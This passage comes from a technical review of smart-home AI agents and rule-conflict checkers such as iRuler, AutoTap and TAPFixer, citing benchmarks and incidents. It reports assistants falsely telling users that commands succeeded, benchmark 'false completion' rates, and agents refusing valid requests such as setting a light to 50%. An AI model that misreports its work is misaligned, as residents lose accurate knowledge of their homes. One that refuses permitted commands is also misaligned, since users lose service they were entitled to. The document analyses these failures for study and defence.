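The best-known result, GPT-4o's 0% success rate on invalid requests involving several devices, probably overstates the danger. GPT-4o scored 55% on the same instructions under a measure that gives credit for partly correct answers, and four examples raised its success rate to 62%. Much of the trouble seems to have been how the model formatted its answers. Li and colleagues found formatting mistakes, such as unwanted quotation marks around a heating mode, in about a third of GPT-4o's errors.

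A resident would be more likely to notice the errors in their other examples. In one, GPT-4o sent a command to an air purifier in a storage room that had none. In another, the user asked to lower the volume by 3 from 28, and the model set it to 20 instead of 25. It also refused to set the master bedroom light to 50%, apparently because the light was off. A model that rejects too many instructions can do well on invalid ones and badly on valid ones, as GPT-4o did when given no examples.

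These scores are out of date. *When Harnesses Evolve, Which Models Should Follow?* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports results for newer models on two of the five types. DeepSeek-V4-Pro succeeded on 75.1% of valid and 83.5% of invalid requests involving several devices. In the 2025 tests, the older DeepSeek-V3 scored 54.7% and 11.3% when given four examples. The comparison is rough because the two groups may have used different prompts.

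Su and colleagues also improved a much smaller model, Qwen3.5-9B, by training it and rewriting its harness, the software that supplies its prompts and tools and controls its steps. Its success rate on valid requests rose from 10.9% to 75.5%, ahead of DeepSeek-V4-Pro by one instruction out of 245. The gain shows how much performance can depend on training and the harness, but it may not carry over to other homes because the training and test instructions both came from HomeBench.

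Su and colleagues did not test mixed instructions, the type with the lowest scores in 2025. *Increasing Resilience of Smart Home Agents* (2026) focuses on that type because of those low scores, citing a best score of 38%. SynthDCB contains similar tasks, in which one part of a request is possible and another is not. GPT-6.1 Terra succeeded on 99% of these tasks and Gemini 3.8 Flash on 96%. When the whole request was impossible, they succeeded on 90% and 92%, respectively.

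SynthDCB gives the agent more help than HomeBench did. The agent can look up which devices exist, has to fetch a device's functions before using them, and has a special call for reporting that something is impossible. Home agents on real platforms can often look up devices too. Under such conditions, commands to missing devices have become uncommon for large models.

Small models remain much weaker, which matters to people who run a model on a computer at home. Several of the smallest models that Zhu and colleagues tested succeeded on fewer than 5% of the impossible requests. *Trail* (2026) gives examples from a home with only two lights, a thermostat and a front-door lock. One version of Qwen2.5 tried to turn on a bedroom air conditioner that the home did not have, and a smaller version set a light's brightness to 150.

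### The wrong device

A command to a device the home doesn't have is easy to catch, because the platform can check its list of the home's devices, reject the command and return an error. The same kind of check can reject a brightness of 150 if the limit is 100.

These checks do not help when the agent picks a real device that the resident did not mean. If a resident asks for the bedroom light and the agent turns off the hall light, the device and action are both valid. *Trail* also distinguishes invalid commands from misread requests, and concludes that a model must work out an ambiguous request from context or decline to act. For one request in its four-device home, every small model tested produced a command that could leave the front door unlocked.

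An agent can also send the right device the wrong kind of instruction. *Google is cleaning up Home's messiest bugs* (Schenck, 2026) reports that in October 2026 Google was trying to fix a problem in which its devices confused ordinary timers with sleep timers, which stop music or video. If a resident wants an alert in 30 minutes and gets a sleep timer, the instruction is well-formed but does the wrong thing.

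### Reporting success when nothing happened

A rule that fails usually fails silently. An agent answers the resident, so it can also give a false account of what it did.

In early September 2026, dozens of people with smartwatches running Wear OS, Google's watch software, reported on Reddit that Gemini told them it had carried out their commands when nothing had happened (McNeal, 2026, *Wear OS users can't get Gemini to control their smart home*). The first person to post had the problem with lights, an air conditioner, a vacuum cleaner and other devices. The reports came from owners of Pixel, Galaxy and OnePlus watches.

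Gemini still worked on phones and smart speakers, and the Google Home app still worked on the watches. This suggests a fault in how Gemini on the watch connects to the home, but the published reports do not identify the cause. The model may have reported success without waiting for a result, or other software may have returned a false success message. In the second case, even a perfect model would have given the resident the same false answer. Google later said that it had fixed the fault (Horne, 2026, *Gemini’s rough patch with smart home controls has spread to Android Auto*).

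Horne mainly reports a different failure, which appeared on 18 September. Some people using Android Auto, Google's system for car screens, found that Gemini refused commands it had accepted for months. When one user asked it to turn on the air conditioning, Gemini replied that it "cannot control smart home devices through Google Maps while driving". Other users had trouble outside Android Auto, while one said the same commands worked in the Gemini app.

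Google had not replied to Horne's questions when the article appeared, and Horne found no confirmed cause. Either a fault or a deliberate change on Google's servers could explain the refusals. A refusal is less misleading than a false "done" because the resident knows the air conditioner is still off.

Benchmarks give only a loose idea of how often agents wrongly report success. Zhu and colleagues count a "false completion" whenever an agent ends a task itself without having met all the requirements. GPT-6 Astra did so in 17.5% of attempts, which is nearly all of its failures. However, an agent in this test can end an attempt before the turn limit only by declaring that it has finished, and the count includes tasks in which it did most of the work correctly. On one type of task, 129 of Astra's 132 failed attempts contained the right list of devices plus an unrequested answer. The 17.5% is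 therefore not an estimate of how often the agent would tell a resident that a light was on when it was off.

A simple defence is to read the device's state again after the command and compare it with the request. This would detect a light that never came on, provided the reading came from the device and not from a stored record of the last command.

### Whether stronger models make the catalogues obsolete

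One objection to using the old catalogues at all is that, if models keep improving as they have on HomeBench, the mistakes people made in 2015 or 2019 may have little relevance to agents. People confused events with states because they had little training and a poor editor. A strong model can read every published list of automation errors, look up exact values and notice that a request has no off time. On SynthDCB, GPT-6 Astra already succeeds on 98% of tasks that ask it only to operate devices.

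The objection is convincing for errors within a single request, such as wrong values, confused triggers and forgotten reversals. These become less likely as models improve, and explanations of a model's choices can expose any that remain.

Rule interactions are harder to dismiss because they depend on facts outside the request. When the agent turns on the heater at 16:30, it picks the right device and action, and HomeBench would mark the call as correct. To foresee the open window, the agent needs to know that Rule 1 exists, how fast the room warms and that nobody will be home at 17:30. Home Assistant's "Device control" tools show a model the heater's state, which does not include the rules that the heater's warmth might trigger. If the window rule is in another company's app, even a stronger model may have no way to read it, though it could guess that such a rule exists and ask.

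Physical effects are also harder for models than device settings. Some SynthDCB tasks require the agent to change a room's conditions, such as its temperature, and the simulator checks whether the change happens. GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 82% of these tasks, and the best of the 22 models succeeded on 87%. None of the benchmark's five task families concerns rules already active in the home, so the benchmark does not test the heater and window case.

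A defender of the objection could reply that a model shown all three rules and the heating rate needs only simple arithmetic to work out when the window will open. This is a good reason to give agents read access to rules, but a model may not use the information it has. *SmartBench* (Zou, Yan and colleagues, 2026) gave 13 models a snapshot of 62 devices and asked whether anything was wrong, such as an air conditioner cooling while a heater ran, or a door unlocked while the resident was away. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was right 66.1% of the time, and 57.8% of the time on problems that showed up only in a sequence of events. Newer models may do better, but these tests asked the model to look for a problem, while an agent asked to warm a bedroom would also have to think of looking for one.

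Some errors depend on a resident's beliefs, which the home's rules and device states do not record. For example, a resident may assume that the front door relocks itself. The agent can discover this assumption only by asking the resident or by saying what the door will do.

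## Finding harmful interactions between rules

A checker has to examine the agent's command and the household's rules together to predict that heating the bedroom will open the window. *Charting the Attack Surface of Trigger-Action IoT Platforms* (Wang, Datta and colleagues, 2019) defines six classes of harmful interaction between rules and presents iRuler, a program that searches for them before anything runs. The paper covers attacks as well as accidents. A burglar who can make a voice assistant turn on a heater could use a rule like Rule 1 to open a window.

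### Explicit and implicit chaining

One rule can trigger another in two ways. In explicit chaining, the first rule's action directly produces the event that triggers the second rule, and the action and event belong to the same service. For example, one rule unlocks the door when a sensor detects motion, and another sends a text message when the door unlocks. Both rules name the lock, so a program can find the link by matching the first rule's action to the second rule's trigger.

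In implicit chaining, one rule triggers another through something they share, such as the air in a room. Rule 1 does not name the heater, so matching device names across the rules cannot reveal the link.

### Six classes of interaction

iRuler represents the rules as a graph in which every trigger, condition and action is a node. An arrow between two nodes means that one can affect the other. Each condition has the value 1 when it holds and 0 when it does not, and a rule without a condition gets one that is always 1. When a trigger occurs, activity spreads along the arrows. It passes through triggers and actions freely, but through a condition only if its value is 1. Actions can also switch conditions on or off. A path is one route that the activity can take.

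In the table, *t*, *c* and *a* are one rule's trigger, condition and action, and *b* is another rule's action. The action *a′* is the opposite of *a*, as unlocking is the opposite of locking. The letter *p* stands for a path, "∃" means "there is" and "⇒" means "leads to".

| Class | What goes wrong | In symbols | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Condition bypass | An action happens without the condition meant to guard it | ∃*p*: *t*, *a* ∈ *p* and *c* ∉ *p* | One rule opens the window above 30 °C only if someone is home, and another opens it above 30 °C regardless |
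| Condition block | Another action stops the condition from holding | On every *p*: *b* ⇒ *c* = 0 | One rule reports motion at the door while the alarm is armed, and another disarms the alarm on the same motion |
| Action revert | An action leads to its own reversal | ∃*p*: *a* ⇒ *a′* | One rule turns on a light, and another turns lights off whenever one comes on |
| Action conflict | One trigger leads to opposite actions in an unknown order | ∃*p*₁, *p*₂: *t*, *a* ∈ *p*₁; *t*, *a′* ∈ *p*₂; *p*₁ ⊄ *p*₂ | The same motion makes one rule lock the door and another unlock it |
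| Action loop | An action leads back to itself | ∃*p*: *a* ⇒ *a* | A new appointment makes IFTTT phone the user, and a missed call creates a new appointment |
| Action duplicate | Two paths lead to the same action | ∃*p*₁ ≠ *p*₂: *a* ∈ *p*₁ and *a* ∈ *p*₂ | Two rules each give a patient the same dose of medicine |

A revert always ends the same way because the first action leads to the second, but the result of a conflict depends on which command the platform happens to run last. Wang and colleagues note that two different triggers can also cause a conflict. For example, if one rule unlocks the door on motion and another locks it at 11pm, they conflict when someone moves at 11pm.

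Condition block has a second form, not covered by the formula, in which no rule ever makes the condition true. For example, a rule may report motion only when the alarm is armed, but no rule arms it. This is a fault only if nobody arms the alarm by hand or asks an agent to do it, because then the motion report never arrives.

### How iRuler searches

iRuler works in four steps.

1. It parses each rule into an event, a constraint on that event, a condition about anything else, and a command. Rule 1 becomes a change in the bedroom temperature, the constraint "above 25 °C", no condition, and the command to open the window.
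2. It adds data about the devices. The entry for a simple heater lists one setting (on or off), two commands, and the fact that turning the heater on raises the temperature by one unit per time step. A separate file gives each device's location, so a heater in the bedroom does not affect a rule about the living room.
3. It turns all this into transitions, which are the permitted changes from one state of the home to the next. A command changes a device and produces an event that may trigger more rules. Time moves forward only when nothing else can happen. To save work, iRuler skips clock times and temperatures that no rule mentions.
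4. It takes each combination of device states as a starting point and searches for a reachable state that shows one of the problems. The search stops after a set number of transitions, which is 15 in the researchers' example.

A constraint solver keeps the last step manageable because the search does not have to try every temperature. The search records conditions such as "the temperature is above 25 °C", and the solver checks whether any value could satisfy all of them at once. If none can, the search drops that branch.

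iRuler returns the state that shows any problem it finds, but it may miss problems beyond the depth it searched.

### The search in the example household

None of the household's three rules turns on the heater, but iRuler's starting states include some in which it is already on. From such a state, the search finds that the heater can warm the bedroom past 25 °C over time, and Rule 1 then opens the window.

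However, this path fits none of the six classes. Opening a window is not the opposite of turning on a heater, and no action repeats. iRuler would report the path as a fault only if someone added a safety property such as "no window is open while nobody is home". The path would become an action loop if the household added a rule that starts the heater whenever the bedroom gets cold, because the open window would cool the room and the heater would start again. *SHACR* (Marghalani, Aljoby and Arslan, 2026) describes this loop.

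Rules 2 and 3 produce an action conflict if a resident arrives at exactly 23:00. The search reaches one state with the door locked and another with it unlocked.

The unlocked door after a 23:40 arrival also falls outside the six classes. Only Rule 3 acts at that moment, so there is no opposing command to detect. Finding this fault also requires a stated property.

Delays make the 23:00 conflict more likely than it looks. *TAPInspector* (Yu and Liu, 2021) notes that IFTTT usually takes a minute or two to check for new events, but sometimes takes up to 15 minutes. Suppose a resident gets home at 22:55 and uses a key. If the platform detects the arrival ten minutes late, Rule 3 unlocks the door at 23:05, just after Rule 2 locked it.

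### How common these problems might be

Wang and colleagues tested iRuler on IFTTT, a web platform where people share rules called "applets". In October 2018 they collected 315,393 applets, which used 674 services such as Gmail and various device brands.

They first had to work out which actions could cause which triggers, because the services do not publish their internal workings. Assuming that every action in a service could cause every trigger in the same service would give 6,637 links, many of them false, such as one from locking a door to a rise in humidity.

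To remove the false links, the researchers trained a classifier on the services' text descriptions. It picks out the main verb and object of each description, such as "turn off" and "air conditioner", and compares their meanings. Two of the researchers spent 45 hours labelling the links in 512 services to train and test it. The version they emphasise removed 72% of the false links and wrongly rejected 9.2% of the true ones. These rates include services from the training set, so the classifier would probably do worse on new ones.

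Users' installed rules are private, so the iRuler researchers built synthetic sets of 2 to 60 rules. In one method, they moved at random through the graph of linked rules, favouring applets with many installations. iRuler found at least one potential problem in 66% of these sets.

This figure may overstate the problem in real homes because the rule sets are synthetic, and no household is known to have installed these combinations. People can remove rules that cause problems, and a random walk along the links between rules probably favours rules that interact. The figure also combines small and large sets, and a set of 60 rules has many more chances to contain a problem than a set of five.

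These problems are only potential ones, because IFTTT does not publish the applets' conditions or values such as temperature thresholds. The researchers therefore assumed that every possible link takes effect, so any heater warms the room enough to trigger any temperature rule. The most common problem was duplication, which is often harmless, and many shared applets do the same thing. In a separate test, which assumed that applet authors use everything they publish, about one in five authors with at least ten active rules had a problem other than duplication.

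Other errors lower the 66% figure. iRuler did not have the applets' conditions, so it could not check for condition bypass or condition block, and the classifier had discarded some true links. The figure could therefore be too high or too low, and is a poor estimate of how many homes have a harmful interaction.

The individual findings are more persuasive. One applet disconnected a device from Wi-Fi as soon as the device turned on, so it could not receive further commands. The longest loop ran through nine rules in a set of 30, and few people would notice it by reading the rules.

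### Physical effects that a simple model gets wrong

Temperature changes slowly, and this affects which rule fires first. Yu and Liu describe a home with three rules: turn on the heater below 10 °C, open the window above 20 °C, and turn off the heater above 26 °C. A checker that ignores the delay would treat the last two as firing together and report no danger. In a real room, the window opens first. Cold air then keeps the temperature below 26 °C, so the heater never turns off.

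The example household could have the same problem. The agent might start the heater and add an instruction to stop it at 26 °C. Rule 1 would open the window just above 25 °C, and on a cold enough afternoon the room would never reach 26 °C. The heater would keep running with the window open, even though the agent had remembered to include a reversal.

*Discovering IoT Physical Channel Vulnerabilities* (Ozmen, Celik and colleagues, 2021) measured physical effects in a real house with 14 devices, six sensors and 39 apps. The researchers ran each device for 30 minutes while recording the sensors, and used the recordings to tune a model called IoTSeer. It found 16 violations of their safety policies, all of which they reproduced in the house. In five of them, a robot vacuum set off the motion sensor, which in at least one case unlocked a door. In three others, the combined noise of an air conditioner,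 a washer and a dryer triggered rules that respond to sound.

The researchers concluded that iRuler would have found none of the 16, even with a correct list of which devices affect which sensors. Another tool, IoTMon, would have found two and raised 18 false alarms. For example, it would have flagged the oven as a possible trigger for a temperature rule, although the oven did not warm the house enough to trigger it.

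This comparison favours IoTSeer because 14 of the 16 violations break policies about whether an effect was intended, and Ozmen and colleagues wrote those policies. iRuler could trace the path from the vacuum to the door if its device data included the link, but it has no class that would mark the path as wrong. The 18 false alarms show a more general problem, since they come from treating every possible effect as strong.

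Measurements can also go out of date when devices are moved. When the researchers moved the television and two kinds of sensor, three of the physical effects behind the violations disappeared and two new ones appeared. In the example household, the heating rate of 1 °C every ten minutes might no longer be accurate if someone moved the temperature sensor closer to the heater.

### Rules with too few triggers

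A rule can also fail by firing too rarely. Nandi and Ernst's tool TrigGen checks for missing triggers one rule at a time. It lists every device state that the rule's action refers to, leaves out any that the rule sets before reading, and treats the rest as necessary triggers. By this standard, 77 of the 96 openHAB rules in their test had too few triggers.

One of those rules turned on Christmas lamps when the residents woke up, if they were at home. If they were awake but out, the lamps stayed off when they came back, because coming home did not trigger the rule.

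TrigGen produced a correct list for 91 of the 96 rules. It failed on the other five because their action parts did not mention the device that should trigger them. It also gives a basic warning when rules change the same device, and 11 of its 18 warnings were correct.

The count of 77 depends on the assumption that a rule should run whenever anything it reads changes. This makes sense for a rule that keeps lamps on whenever everyone is home and awake, but not for the rule "if the front door opens, while it is dark outside, turn on the hall light". TrigGen would count nightfall as a missing trigger, and adding that trigger would turn the light on at dusk if the door was open.

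Suppose the example household makes Rule 1 safer by adding the condition "while somebody is home". When the bedroom passes 25 °C at about 17:30, the window now stays shut. TrigGen would suggest adding the resident's arrival as a second trigger. This trigger would help on a hot summer day, but on this winter afternoon it would open the window just as the resident walked in, expecting a warm room.

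The same check would work on standing rules that an agent writes, but not on one-off commands.

### Different names for the same conflict

Someone comparing these tools has to translate between their vocabularies. Huang, Chaki and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey on Conflict Detection in IoT-based Smart Homes*, found similar problems under the names "inter-rule vulnerabilities", "interference threats", "feature interaction" and "attack chain", among others. They propose five types of their own:

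- An actuation conflict occurs when two rules give the same device incompatible commands.
- A preference conflict occurs when two rules choose different values for the same setting, such as 20 and 25 degrees on an air conditioner.
- A state impact conflict occurs when a device's new state accidentally triggers or disables another rule.
- A direct environment impact conflict does the same through something like temperature or humidity.
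- An indirect environment impact conflict occurs when two devices affect the same part of the environment, as when a window lets in hot air while the air conditioner is running.

The next table gives the closest name in each scheme for the household's two problems.

| Scheme | The heater's warmth opens the window | Rules 2 and 3 both act at 23:00 |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Implicit chaining | Action conflict |
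| Yu and Liu | Action-trigger interaction | Action overriding |
| Huang and colleagues | Direct environment impact conflict | Actuation conflict |
| Marghalani and colleagues | Semantic conflict | Logical conflict |

The word "physical" is especially confusing because researchers use it differently. Ozmen and colleagues call the link between heater and window a physical interaction. Marghalani and colleagues reserve "physical conflict" for longer chains through the home's devices and wiring, as when a rule turns off a smart plug and cuts the power to a security camera.

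Translation can also lose information. Huang and colleagues classify condition bypass, action revert and action conflict as types of actuation conflict. Their formula for actuation conflict requires one rule to turn a device on and another to turn it off, but in a condition bypass both rules give the same command. A tool that followed the formula would therefore miss the bypass. A tool's formal definition of "conflict" is a better guide to what it detects than the name.

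### Checking one proposed action

iRuler starts from a fixed set of rules, while a home agent adds commands that no rule contains. These commands are easier to analyse than IFTTT's text descriptions. In *SMH-Bench*, for example, an agent that schedules the dining-room light for eight every morning has to supply a time, a device number and the command "turn_on" in separate fields. A checker can read these directly, though it still needs the existing rules and the devices' physical effects.

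The agent also creates a new form of condition bypass. If the household allows Rule 1 to open the window only while somebody is home, that condition restricts only Rule 1. An agent with access to the window can still open it in an empty house with a one-off command.

The way to check an agent that takes the least computation is to test each action as the agent proposes it. The checker reads the current state of the home, loads the standing rules and any waiting workflows, applies the action and searches the states that could follow. For the 16:30 heater command, the search shows that Rule 1 will open the window before the resident is due. The agent could then suggest stopping at 25 °C, which does not trigger Rule 1.

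Because this search begins from one state, it can miss problems that depend on later events. For example, someone might be home at 16:30 and leave at 17:00. The heater command passes the check, but the window still opens in an empty house. The checker could find this problem by treating a departure as possible at any time, but it would then also warn households in which everyone stays home all evening.

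The current state is less useful for checking scheduled workflows and standing rules, because the home may have changed by the time they run.

### Allowing any action the agent could take

A checker can instead let the agent issue any available command, at any time and from any starting state. The example household has only 32 states if the checker records whether the heater is on, the window is open, the door is locked, somebody is home and the bedroom is above 25 °C. The number grows quickly in larger homes. Menezes, Schuler and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Knox* that 30 devices with four settings each have more than 10¹⁸ combined states.

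Their tool, also called Knox, checks routines (lists of commands that run in order) against stated safety properties. It allows any starting state and any start time for each routine. If *R* routines have *k* commands each, their commands can interleave in (*Rk*)!/(*k*!)ᴿ orders. Three routines of three commands give 1,680 orders, and seven routines of seven commands give about 7 × 10³⁶.

Knox examines combinations of how far each routine has got, instead of trying each order. There are (*k* + 1)ᴿ of these combinations, or 64 in the smaller case and about 2.1 million in the larger. For each one, Knox assumes the worst about any device that no routine has set, or that different routines have set differently. Menezes and colleagues prove that this method misses no violation within their model. However, it also reports some violations that cannot happen. In tests with two or three short routines,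 these made up less than 4% of the reports.

For an agent, the share of unhelpful warnings would be much higher. For example, an agent might propose turning on the heater when the property to check is "if the window is open, the heater is off". No routine has set the window, so Knox treats it as open and reports a violation. The report counts as correct because the home could have started with the window open, but it is no use at 16:30, when the sensor shows that the window is closed.

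| | One proposed action, from the current state | Any action, from any state |
|---|---|---|
| Starting states | 1 | 32 in the example household, and more than 10¹⁸ with 30 devices of four settings each |
| Missed problems | Those that depend on later commands, or on events the search leaves out | Those outside the model, such as device failures in Knox |
| False alarms | Few, if the sensor readings and physical effects are accurate | Many, from states the home is not in and commands the agent would not give |

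Checking smaller groups of rules reduces the work but misses some problems. TapChecker, an older tool, compares rules in pairs, so it can miss a violation that requires three rules. Menezes and colleagues extended it to groups of three, but the extended version still missed up to 12.2% of the violations they planted.

Another drawback of allowing any action is that a property can fail regardless of the household's rules. If the agent can operate the window, the property "no window is open while nobody is home" fails immediately because the agent could open it.

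The method is more informative about devices the agent is not allowed to operate. Suppose a home has the motion rule from Ozmen and colleagues' experiment, and the owner gives an agent access to the robot vacuum but not to the locks. The agent could start the vacuum, which would trigger the motion sensor and make the rule unlock the door. An owner could run this check while deciding which devices to let the agent control, when a search that takes several minutes would not delay a command.

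## Checking rules against stated safety properties

iRuler would report the path from the heater to the open window only if someone had stated that no window may be open while nobody is home. Two other tools start from statements like this one. They check a home's rules against them and then write changes to the rules that remove the violations. Zhang, He and colleagues, in *AutoTap* (2019), introduced one of these tools, and Zhang (2022), in *End-User Programming in Smart Homes with Trigger-Action Programs*, describes it in full. Yu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *TAPFixer*, present a later tool that also models delays and physical effects such as heating.

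### Writing a property as a formula

Both tools translate properties into linear temporal logic, a notation for statements about how a system changes over time. A formula is true or false of a run, which is a sequence of the home's states. Safety properties need only a few symbols.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| ¬ | not |
| ∧ | and |
| → | if … then |
| G | in every state from now on |
| F | in at least one state, now or later |
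| X | in the next state |

Let *away* mean that nobody is home and *open* mean that the bedroom window is open. "The window is never open while nobody is home" then becomes:

G(*away* → ¬*open*)

The formula ¬F(*away* ∧ *open*) means that the home never reaches a state where nobody is home and the window is open. Equivalently, the window is not open in any state where nobody is home. A home with several windows needs one such formula for each.

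The difference between events and states matters in safety properties as much as in rules. "The window is never open while nobody is home" describes a state, but changing "is never open" to "never *opens*" makes it describe an event. AutoTap marks events with @ and would write the event version as ¬F(*away* ∧ X @*opens*). A resident who goes out and leaves the window open violates the state version but not the event version.

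### The properties people write

AutoTap's users fill in templates, which the tool translates into formulas. To design the templates, the researchers asked owners of smart devices to write ten statements each that should always hold in their homes, with few exceptions. Half of the participants saw four examples first. Seven templates covered nearly all the statements from the 71 usable responses.

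| Template | Share, no examples seen | Share, examples seen |
|---|---|---|
| [state] should always/never be active | 40.6% | 14.7% |
| [event] should never happen | 24.1% | 14.5% |
| [state] should always/never be active for more than [time] | 0.9% | 7.5% |
| [states] should always/never occur together | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| [state] should always/never be active while [states] | 1.6% | 7.5% |
| [event] should only/never happen when [states] | 26.3% | 40.7% |
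| [event] should always/never happen within [time] after [event] | 5.3% | 13.8% |

The window property fits the template "[state] should never be active while [states]", which few people used. Many more described an event, as in "My smart window should never be opened while the AC is on." Taken literally, this property allows someone to turn on the air conditioner when the window is already open. The participant may well have wanted to prevent that too, but AutoTap enforces only the literal meaning of the template.

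### How AutoTap removes a violation

AutoTap goes from a property to a set of repaired rules in four steps.

1. It builds a graph of the home's possible states, with arrows for the events that lead from one state to another. The graph covers the devices in the property and anything that can affect them through a rule. Some events, such as the start of rain, are outside the home's control.
2. It translates the opposite of the property into an automaton, a simple machine that reads a run state by state and moves to an "accepting" node once the run has broken the property. AutoTap combines this automaton with the graph of the home. In the combined graph, each node records both the state of the home and whether the run has broken the property.
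3. It finds every arrow that leads from an ordinary node to an accepting one. Zhang calls these arrows bridges. No later event can undo a broken safety property, so no arrow leads back, and every violating run must cross a bridge. Cutting all the bridges therefore removes every violating run and leaves the others intact.
4. It turns each cut into a change to the rules. If an existing rule causes the step, AutoTap narrows that rule's condition. Otherwise it adds a rule whose trigger is the event on the bridge and whose action leads straight out of the forbidden state. It rejects actions that no device can perform, such as stopping the rain, and actions that would break another property.

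In the example household, the forbidden state is an open window with nobody home. Applying the method by hand reveals three ways the household can reach that state, each with its own repair.

| Way into the forbidden state | Repair |
|---|---|
| The bedroom passes 25 °C while nobody is home, and Rule 1 opens the window | Add "while somebody is home" to Rule 1 |
| The last resident leaves while the window is open | New Rule 4: when the last resident leaves, while the window is open, close the window |
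| Something else opens the window while nobody is home | New Rule 5: when the window opens, while nobody is home, close the window |

Adding the condition to Rule 1 is not enough to fix the problem. Suppose the bedroom passes 25 °C at noon while a resident is home. Rule 1 correctly opens the window, and the resident goes out at one o'clock. Without Rule 4, the window stays open in an empty house.

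AutoTap would leave the heater out of the graph because no rule connects it to the window. The tool can still find the fault in Rule 1 because the bedroom might pass 25 °C for any reason, including sunshine. AutoTap therefore does not need to model how fast the room warms up, but it would give the same warning in a home whose bedroom never gets that hot.

Rules 4 and 5 end the forbidden state after it begins rather than preventing it, and AutoTap treats the time it lasts as too short to count. In a real home, the state lasts as long as the motor takes to close the window, plus any delay on the platform.

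### Results for AutoTap

The researchers also tested whether people find it easier to state properties than to write rules. They gave 78 participants either AutoTap's templates or an ordinary rule editor, and each participant attempted 7 of 14 tasks. The share of correct answers was higher with the templates on every task, and the difference was statistically significant on five.

Templates helped most when a goal required several rules. In one task, a robot vacuum kept getting caught in the drawstring of the open curtains. The single property "the vacuum is never on while the curtains are open" solves this, and over 55% of template users wrote a correct solution. The rule editor requires two rules, one for the vacuum starting and one for the curtains opening, and fewer than 5% of the participants using it wrote both. When one rule was enough, the two groups did about equally well.

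The tasks favoured the templates, since the researchers based the tasks on statements people had written in the earlier study. The templates also caused a new kind of error. Some participants wrote that open curtains and a running vacuum "should always occur together", apparently to link the two. A home that enforced this property would start the vacuum every time someone opened the curtains.

Given the 158 correct sets of properties from this study, AutoTap produced working rules for 157. The exception required the home to close and lock an oven door when a particular person entered the kitchen. AutoTap can add only one action per bridge, and this case needed two.

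For the repair test, the researchers introduced faults into 10 correct sets of rules to create 25 faulty versions. AutoTap repaired 23 of them, restoring the original rules in 13 cases. One failure involved a rule that set the thermostat to 81 °F when the temperature rose above 80 °F. The rule kept triggering itself, and because AutoTap ignores states that a rule is about to change, it never found a violation. Ignoring these states lets AutoTap accept a window that is open only briefly, but it can also hide a permanent fault.

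### How TAPFixer searches for a repair

AutoTap cuts the paths that lead to a violation, while TAPFixer searches for a path that avoids it. TAPFixer first uses a model checker to look for a run that breaks the property. If it finds one, it writes an opposite property with the same "if" part and the reverse "then" part. For the household's window, the opposite property is:

G(*away* → *open*)

This means that the window is always open while nobody is home. It is stronger than the logical negation of the original property, which requires only that the window is open at least once while nobody is home.

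TAPFixer then loosens its model of the home so that the rules can behave in new ways. For example, Rule 1 might depend on whether anyone is home, or a new rule might close the window when someone leaves. The model checker searches the loosened model for a run that breaks the opposite property. Any such run includes a state with nobody home and the window closed, so it may show how to repair the rules.

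Many of these runs are useless. In one, the window might stay closed only because the weather changed, which no rule can cause. TAPFixer discards such runs, along with any in which the original violation still occurs. It applies each repair drawn from the remaining runs to the original model and checks the property again. If the check fails, it tightens the loosened model to exclude that repair and tries again, up to a set limit.

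In an example from Yu, Xu and colleagues, a heater can stay on in an empty house. TAPFixer adds the condition "the user is at home" to the rule that starts the heater, and adds a new rule that turns the heater off when the user leaves. The window needs the same two changes.

### Results for TAPFixer

The researchers collected 1,177 rules, 149 from SmartThings apps and 1,028 from IFTTT. They drew from these at random to form 110 groups of 15 to 30 rules and checked the groups against 53 properties. They ran the test twice, first sorting the properties by situation (such as "nobody is home") and then by device.

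| Properties sorted by | Violations found | Repaired | Repair rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Situation | 5,244 | 4,544 | 86.65% |
| Device | 5,335 | 4,460 | 83.60% |
| Both runs | 10,579 | 9,004 | 85.11% |

The 86.65% figure in the paper's abstract covers only the first run. In that run, the repair rate was 99.5% for properties about rain but 69.6% for those about heating and cooling, which are closest to the example household's problem. As with iRuler's test, the groups were random, so the number of violations does not measure how often they occur in real homes.

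TAPFixer's developers also compared it with AutoTap on 25 of the groups. They used only the 22 properties that AutoTap could express.

| Situation | Properties | AutoTap's repair rate | TAPFixer's repair rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone arrives home | 1 | 20% | 44% |
| Nobody is home | 14 | 51% | 75% |
| Heating and cooling | 1 | 8% | 92% |
| Smoke | 4 | 44% | 94% |
| Rain | 2 | 38% | 91% |

Overall, AutoTap failed on 55% of the violations and TAPFixer on 21%. TAPFixer's developers, Yu, Xu and colleagues, ran this comparison, so it may favour their own tool. But it also shows that AutoTap's 23 repairs out of 25 were a poor guide to its performance on larger sets of rules. Yu, Xu and colleagues attribute about half of AutoTap's failures to devices and readings that it cannot model.

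In a smaller test, 23 participants wrote 394 rules for an imaginary home, and TAPFixer repaired 52 of the 55 violations that the researchers analysed. The most common type of violation, with 23 cases, was implicit chaining through a slow change such as a rise in temperature. Participants often wrote separate rules for heaters, air conditioners and windows, and they rarely added conditions. Rule 1 has the same weakness, which suggests that the household's fault is common.

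Checking and repairing a set of 21 rules took between 94 and 267 seconds. A resident could wait that long before installing a standing rule, but not for a one-off command to run.

### A side effect of the repair

With Rule 1 repaired and Rules 4 and 5 added, the household satisfies its window property. The agent still turns on the heater at 16:30 and never turns it off. Before the repair, Rule 1 opened the window and let the heat out. The window now stays closed, so the bedroom keeps warming and is at 28 °C when the resident comes home at 18:00.

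The open window had hidden the agent's missing reversal. Neither tool would report the overheated room unless someone had also stated a temperature limit. A repair can satisfy every stated property and still make the home worse in ways that no property covers, so the result depends heavily on who writes the properties.

### Who states the properties

*Helion* (2019) observes that security experts generally write safety properties from their own understanding of a smart home, and that later tools often reuse them. The paper proposes generating realistic sequences of events in a home and asking a person to judge which resulting states are unsafe.

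TAPFixer's 53 properties also come largely from earlier lists, and they fit the example household badly. The seven about windows cover rain, smoke, carbon monoxide and carbon dioxide, but not an open window in an empty house, so TAPFixer would accept Rule 1 unless the residents added a property for that case. The list does require the heater to be off when the user is neither at home nor nearby, so the resident's request for a warm bedroom itself violates a property.

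Properties can also conflict with each other. TAPFixer's list requires an open window when there is smoke, which contradicts the household's property if a fire starts while everyone is out. When two properties conflict, AutoTap reports that no rules can satisfy both and leaves the choice to the user. TAPFixer settles such conflicts with a built-in ranking that puts carbon monoxide above rain, for example.

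Residents could instead write their own lists of safety properties. McCall, Zeng and colleagues (2023) surveyed 447 smart-home users in the United States for *Towards Usable Security Analysis Tools for Trigger-Action Programming*. Of these, 174 worked on properties, and the other 273 looked for suspicious patterns in rules and repaired faulty rules.

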